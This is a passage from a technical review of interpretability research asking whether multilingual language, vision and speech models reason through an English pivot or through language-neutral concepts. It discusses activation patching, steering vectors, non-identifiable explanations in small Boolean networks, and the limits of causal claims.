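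The questions and answers in the picture and sound tests were also in English. A harder test could use colours that English groups together. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (голубой) and dark blue (синий). If the lens gives "blue" for patches of both shades, a researcher could copy the light patches' hidden states into a run on the dark picture, starting at the layer where "blue" appears, and ask for the colour in Russian. If the answer changes from "синий" to "голубой", the hidden states carry more information than the English word "blue". As before, a model that pivots through English could also pass if its internal English codes were fine enough to separate the two shades.

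### Questions in several languages about one picture

Ye and colleagues intervened in models answering in languages other than English. They used POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture. On one version, LLaVA-1.5 was right 88.5% of the time in English but 63.0% in Spanish. Its middle layers also attended less to the relevant part of the picture when the question wasn't in English.

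In this model, the picture comes before the question, and tokens can't use anything that comes after them. The hidden states of the image patches are therefore identical at every layer whether the question is in English or Spanish. The difference between the two cases has to arise in how the later tokens use those states.

Ye and colleagues changed the output of attention heads in the language model, mostly in layers 10–17. For each chosen head, they calculated the average difference between its output for an English question and for the same question in another language, over $B$ pictures:

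$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(O_i^{\text{English}} - O_i^{\text{other}}\right)$$

Adding a multiple of $S$ raised the Spanish score to 87.3%, and a vector made from English and Chinese questions raised it to 86.7%. The second result is hard to explain if Spanish and Chinese have wholly separate ways of using a picture. It fits a pivot through English, but also a shared code that the model handles best after an English question. Some of the gain might also come from correcting a tendency to say "sí" too often, rather than from better perception, because POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

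A picture seems to have little effect on how some models process text. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) reports that intervening on the visual input barely changed a measure of how far the model converts text to English in its first ten layers. The change was about 0.01 or less in two Qwen2.5-VL models and Gemma 3. If the measure is reliable, the picture doesn't help these models avoid converting text to English in those layers.

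MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2 match pictures with text in many languages. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) traces their failures on low-resource languages to the text encoder, where hidden states for these languages leave the region that the second half of the encoder handles well. The study uses activation patching at the final token. Patching there can succeed trivially because that token supplies the encoder's output, so the study includes patches from unrelated English sentences as a control.

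### Language labels in speech models

Interventions on speech models have mostly concerned which language the model recognises or writes. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, edited the encoder of Whisper large-v3, a system that turns speech into text. Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder then chooses a language and writes the transcript. The researchers averaged the encoder's hidden states for each of 16 languages and found the 15 directions that separate these averages. If $P$ picks out the part of a hidden state along those directions and $c_B$ is the average for language $B$, the edit is

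$$h \leftarrow h - Ph + Pc_B$$

The edit lowered the probability that Whisper assigned to the original language by 0.45, from 0.96, and raised the probability of the new language by 0.20. An equally large edit along random directions had almost no effect. The first edit made Whisper switch to the new language in 28% of recordings. Some of the resulting transcripts were translations, and others spelled the original sounds in the new language's script.

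When Yanuka and colleagues made the decoder use the original language after the edit, its character error rate rose by only 0.02. The encoder's output therefore still contained nearly everything needed for the transcript. This is strong evidence that the language label can be separated from the rest of the speech information, though that information could be mostly about sounds rather than meanings.

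Whisper's transcripts can also omit a language that its encoder has recognised. The researchers joined clips in two languages and found that Whisper usually transcribed only one half. It wrote nothing for the second language in 218 of 286 clips. But a probe showed that the encoder assigned most of the sound in both halves to the right language. The decoder chooses only one language for the whole clip, so a missing half doesn't mean that the encoder failed to recognise its language.

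In two models that transcribe individual speech sounds, a similar edit removed 86–88% of the correctly recognised sounds that occurred in the original language but not the new one. It removed a much smaller share of the sounds common to both languages. Changing a label in one network can therefore cause the kind of selective loss that might suggest separate circuits.

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models*, compared the neurons that best identified the input language for speech with those that did so for text. SeamlessM4T v2 has separate speech and text encoders but one text decoder. In that decoder, only 5–7% of these neurons were the same for speech and text, less than the 14–15% for randomly chosen neurons. In Qwen2-Audio, which has no separate text decoder, the overlap was 45–47%.

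Nakai and colleagues also looked for neurons in SeamlessM4T's decoder that control the output language. They identified these neurons using speech, then changed the neurons' activity while the model repeated written text. This shifted the script of the output 36–49% as much as it did for speech, depending on how many tokens the model had written when the neurons were identified. Speech and text therefore share part of the mechanism for choosing the output language, but few of the neurons that identify the input language. To test whether speech and text also share concepts, a researcher could copy the hidden state for the spoken French word "citron" (lemon) into a prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of a different written word, and see whether the model writes 柠檬 (lemon).

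## How much an intervention can identify

Interventions have shown that wholly separate circuits are very unlikely for simple words, but most of the results fit both a pivot language and language-neutral concepts. A better intervention might settle the choice, or several accounts might remain however many interventions researchers tried. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated the second possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using neural networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

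### Listing every explanation

The networks learned Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. AND returns 1 when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

1. They listed a network's circuits and kept those that still computed the function perfectly after they removed everything else. They then looked for logical operations, such as AND, that fitted the activity of each neuron in the circuit.
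2. They started from an algorithm, such as a formula for XOR made of AND, OR and NOT, and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they copied those neurons' values from a run on another input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. A match had to pass every such swap.

In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, the first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second search covered only two algorithms on this network. Both passed, and together they could be matched to the neurons in 159 different ways.

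Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the second search, and none did in the first. The numbers fell when a network had to learn up to four functions at once. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks.

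The largest counts are less worrying than they look because circuits are counted separately even if they differ by only one unnecessary connection, and because the first search did not require an intervention to confirm a neuron's interpretation. The second search is more troubling because the algorithms it found passed a causal test.

### Two algorithms in the same neurons

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas, of which four passed. Two of these use the same pair of neurons in the first hidden layer. One neuron separates the input 1, 1 from the other three inputs, and its partner separates 0, 0 from the rest. The two algorithms interpret them as follows:

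| Inputs | First algorithm: "not both" AND "at least one" | Second algorithm: NOT ("both" OR "neither") | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 AND 0 | NOT (0 OR 1) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 AND 1 | NOT (0 OR 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 AND 1 | NOT (0 OR 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 AND 1 | NOT (1 OR 0) | 0 |

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, 1 and copies in the first neuron's value from a run on 0, 1. In the first algorithm, "not both" changes from 0 to 1, so the output becomes 1. In the second, "both" changes from 1 to 0, so the output also becomes 1. The two algorithms give the same output for every swap because each label in one is the opposite of a label in the other.

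These can fairly be called one algorithm in two notations, much like toy systems B and C without their labels. But a third formula also passed. It computes XOR and then checks that at least one input is 1, an extra step that never changes the answer on ordinary inputs. This is a different claim about what the network does, and the swaps did not rule it out. Swapping several intermediate values together, instead of one at a time, might have done so.

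### Misleading interventions on languages

Méloux and colleagues did not study languages, so extending their result to multilingual models is an extrapolation. It could apply if a model has backup routes. Suppose a model can answer French questions through either English codes or language-neutral ones, and each route is enough by itself. If a researcher deletes either set of codes alone, French still works, so the model seems to use neither an English pivot nor neutral concepts. French fails only when she deletes both. Testing components in pairs would reveal this, but BLOOM-560M's 384 attention heads already make 73,536 pairs, and pairs would not be enough if a model has more than one backup, which it may.

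An intervention can also make a model do something it doesn't normally do. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a component a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. For example, a model might use a route from English codes to French words only for translation. Inserting an English code while it answers a French question could activate that route and produce a sensible French answer. The experiment would show that the model can use English codes to answer French questions, but not that it ordinarily does.

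To study how to detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions depended on them. The distance between an altered hidden state and normal ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention used a planted pathway. When the models had to choose "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway produced states that were, if anything, closer to normal than those from other interventions, by two common measures.

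A better test was to hold later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and check whether the intervention still worked. This test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of those on a grammar task did, but only when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. Hidden pathways are therefore a risk, but they probably don't often explain why simple swaps work.

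### A shared variable the model doesn't use

The risk is greater when researchers use training to find the direction to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, distributed alignment search. It trains a direction so that swaps along it change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Boguraev and colleagues' experiments on grammar also trained directions this way.

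Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate what can go wrong with a network of three neurons. The first copies the input $x$, but nothing uses it. The second is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed. The third copies $x$ and produces the answer. One such network is

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Suppose we replace the value in a run with $x = 1$ with the value from a run with $x = 5$, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. Both neurons' activations rise by 2, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, as it would be for $x = 5$, even though neither neuron normally contributes to the output.

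Suppose a multilingual model has separate French and Chinese circuits, and an unused signal that is active for spiders in both languages. A search for a shared spider concept could find a direction that combines this signal with a dormant pathway. Swapping along that direction would change the answers in both languages, though neither circuit normally uses it. This problem is less of a risk for Dumas and colleagues because they copied or averaged whole hidden states instead of training a direction.

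Copying the whole state is also a useful check on a trained direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that if a state is split into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping the parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole:

$$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx e_{\text{whole}}$$

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a trained direction in the final hidden state changed the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire state. If the effects roughly add, the rest of the state must have an opposing effect about twice as large as that of replacing the entire state. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the whole state's effect instead of to produce the largest possible one, with nothing else changed. An unusually large effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction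 carries the concept.

If the search is flexible enough, a successful intervention is no evidence of how a model works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping matches any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. It also reported 100% accuracy on swaps in untrained language models with random weights. A search like this could probably find both an English pivot and language-neutral concepts in the same untrained model. Boguraev and colleagues transferred single directions between languages, which is a far less flexible method, so their success is more informative.

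### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, respond to these problems by asking researchers to state exactly what they want to know and which explanations their evidence can't separate. They distinguish observations, interventions and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Applied to languages, the distinctions are:

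| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: the logit lens gives "flower" during a French prompt | The English word can be decoded from that layer | The model uses the English word |
| Intervention: deleting English codes lowers French accuracy on a set of prompts | French answers to those prompts depend on the deleted codes on average | English is the only route, or the result holds for other prompts |
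| Counterfactual: without the codes, the model would have got this French question wrong | The codes were necessary for this answer | They are necessary for other questions |

If inserting the concept of a book into a model makes it output 书, the inserted state is sufficient to change the answer. This doesn't show that the state is necessary, because other states might produce the same answer.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for some questions about transformers, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. However, it is hard to decide what to hold fixed, since other components may compensate for the change.

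Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. In their terms, evidence identifies a set of explanations that it can't distinguish. That set still includes both a pivot language and language-neutral concepts after Dumas and colleagues' averaging test.

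### Many circuits, one mechanism

Some explanations that seem to compete may describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C", the correct continuation was "D". Every test used this task, some with common words and others with rare ones.

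In the largest model, circuits for different frequency ranges shared only 37% of their combined connections, but circuits extracted repeatedly for the same range shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the extraction method. Connections found for just one range helped with the other ranges 81–97% as much as they helped with their own.

This result might have meant that the method couldn't detect separate mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, they silenced components and confirmed that copying and recall used different parts. Their method then met every detection criterion they had fixed in advance, and the connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

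Researchers should apply the same test to French and Chinese circuits. To interpret a 40% overlap between them, researchers need to know how much two French circuits overlap and whether the French circuit works on Chinese prompts. If it works well, that would suggest a shared mechanism, but the study's method can't detect whether the languages use different codes inside the same component.

### Narrowing the choice

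Researchers can exclude many accidental successes by fixing their predictions before running an experiment. Suppose they try an ineffective intervention at 10 strengths in each of 32 layers, and it has a 5% chance of passing at each setting. They should expect it to pass at 16 of the 320 settings by luck. They can avoid mistaking these passes for real effects by choosing the layer and strength on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

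Testing on held-out languages is a stricter version of the same precaution. A researcher could train a direction on French and Chinese, then test it unchanged in Hungarian. A direction that relied only on quirks of the French and Chinese prompts would be unlikely to give the right Hungarian words. A direction that worked through an English pivot would still pass, so the test also needs concepts that differ in how English treats them.

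The words for elder and younger brothers meet this need, and "spider" could serve as a control. If "spider" transfers from Hungarian to Chinese but the model confuses the two kinds of brother, a coarse pivot becomes more plausible. If "spider" doesn't transfer, the intervention has probably failed and provides little evidence about either account. The test would need several concepts of each kind, because "elder brother" might be harder to transfer for some other reason, such as being rarer.

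Finally, researchers could try the procedure on models whose organisation they know. They could build a pivot by joining three separately trained networks, one that translates French into English codes, one that answers from those codes, and one that translates the answer back into French. They could build other models with separate circuits for each language or with language-neutral codes. If the procedure sorts these models correctly, its results on Llama deserve more trust, although Llama might be organised differently from all of them.

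### Accounts that no intervention could separate

Two accounts that agree about every possible intervention may not really differ. Joshi and colleagues explain that pragmatist philosophers took this view of theories with the same practical consequences. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention, are a precedent from physics. They describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions.

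The objection holds in some cases. Whether a neuron means "both" when it is active or "not both" when it is inactive is a choice of notation. Similarly, if every language uses a code in the same way, and the code makes every distinction any of them needs, then whether to call it "fine-grained English" or "language-neutral" is also a choice of notation.

But accounts that no one has separated yet are easy to confuse with accounts that no intervention could separate. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. For languages, a new input, such as the two Chinese words for "short", can separate the accounts, and so can a new edit, such as deleting what only English uses.

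Further training can also distinguish systems that previously gave identical answers. Suppose the English words "hot" and "small" exchange meanings, and researchers train toy systems B and C on English examples of the new usage. The opposite of "hot" is now "large", and the opposite of "small" is "cold". B looks up English words directly in its table of opposites, so it has to change that table. It then gives the wrong opposite for the French word "chaud", because it translates "chaud" to "hot", looks up "large", and translates that to "grand". C can learn the new usage by changing only its English dictionary, in which case it still gives "froid" as the opposite of "chaud".

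A failure in French wouldn't prove that the system was B, because C could also have learned by changing its shared table, which would break French too. French still working would be stronger evidence for C, because B could keep it working only by changing its French dictionary, which English examples give it no reason to do, or by adding a separate dictionary for English, which would turn it into C.
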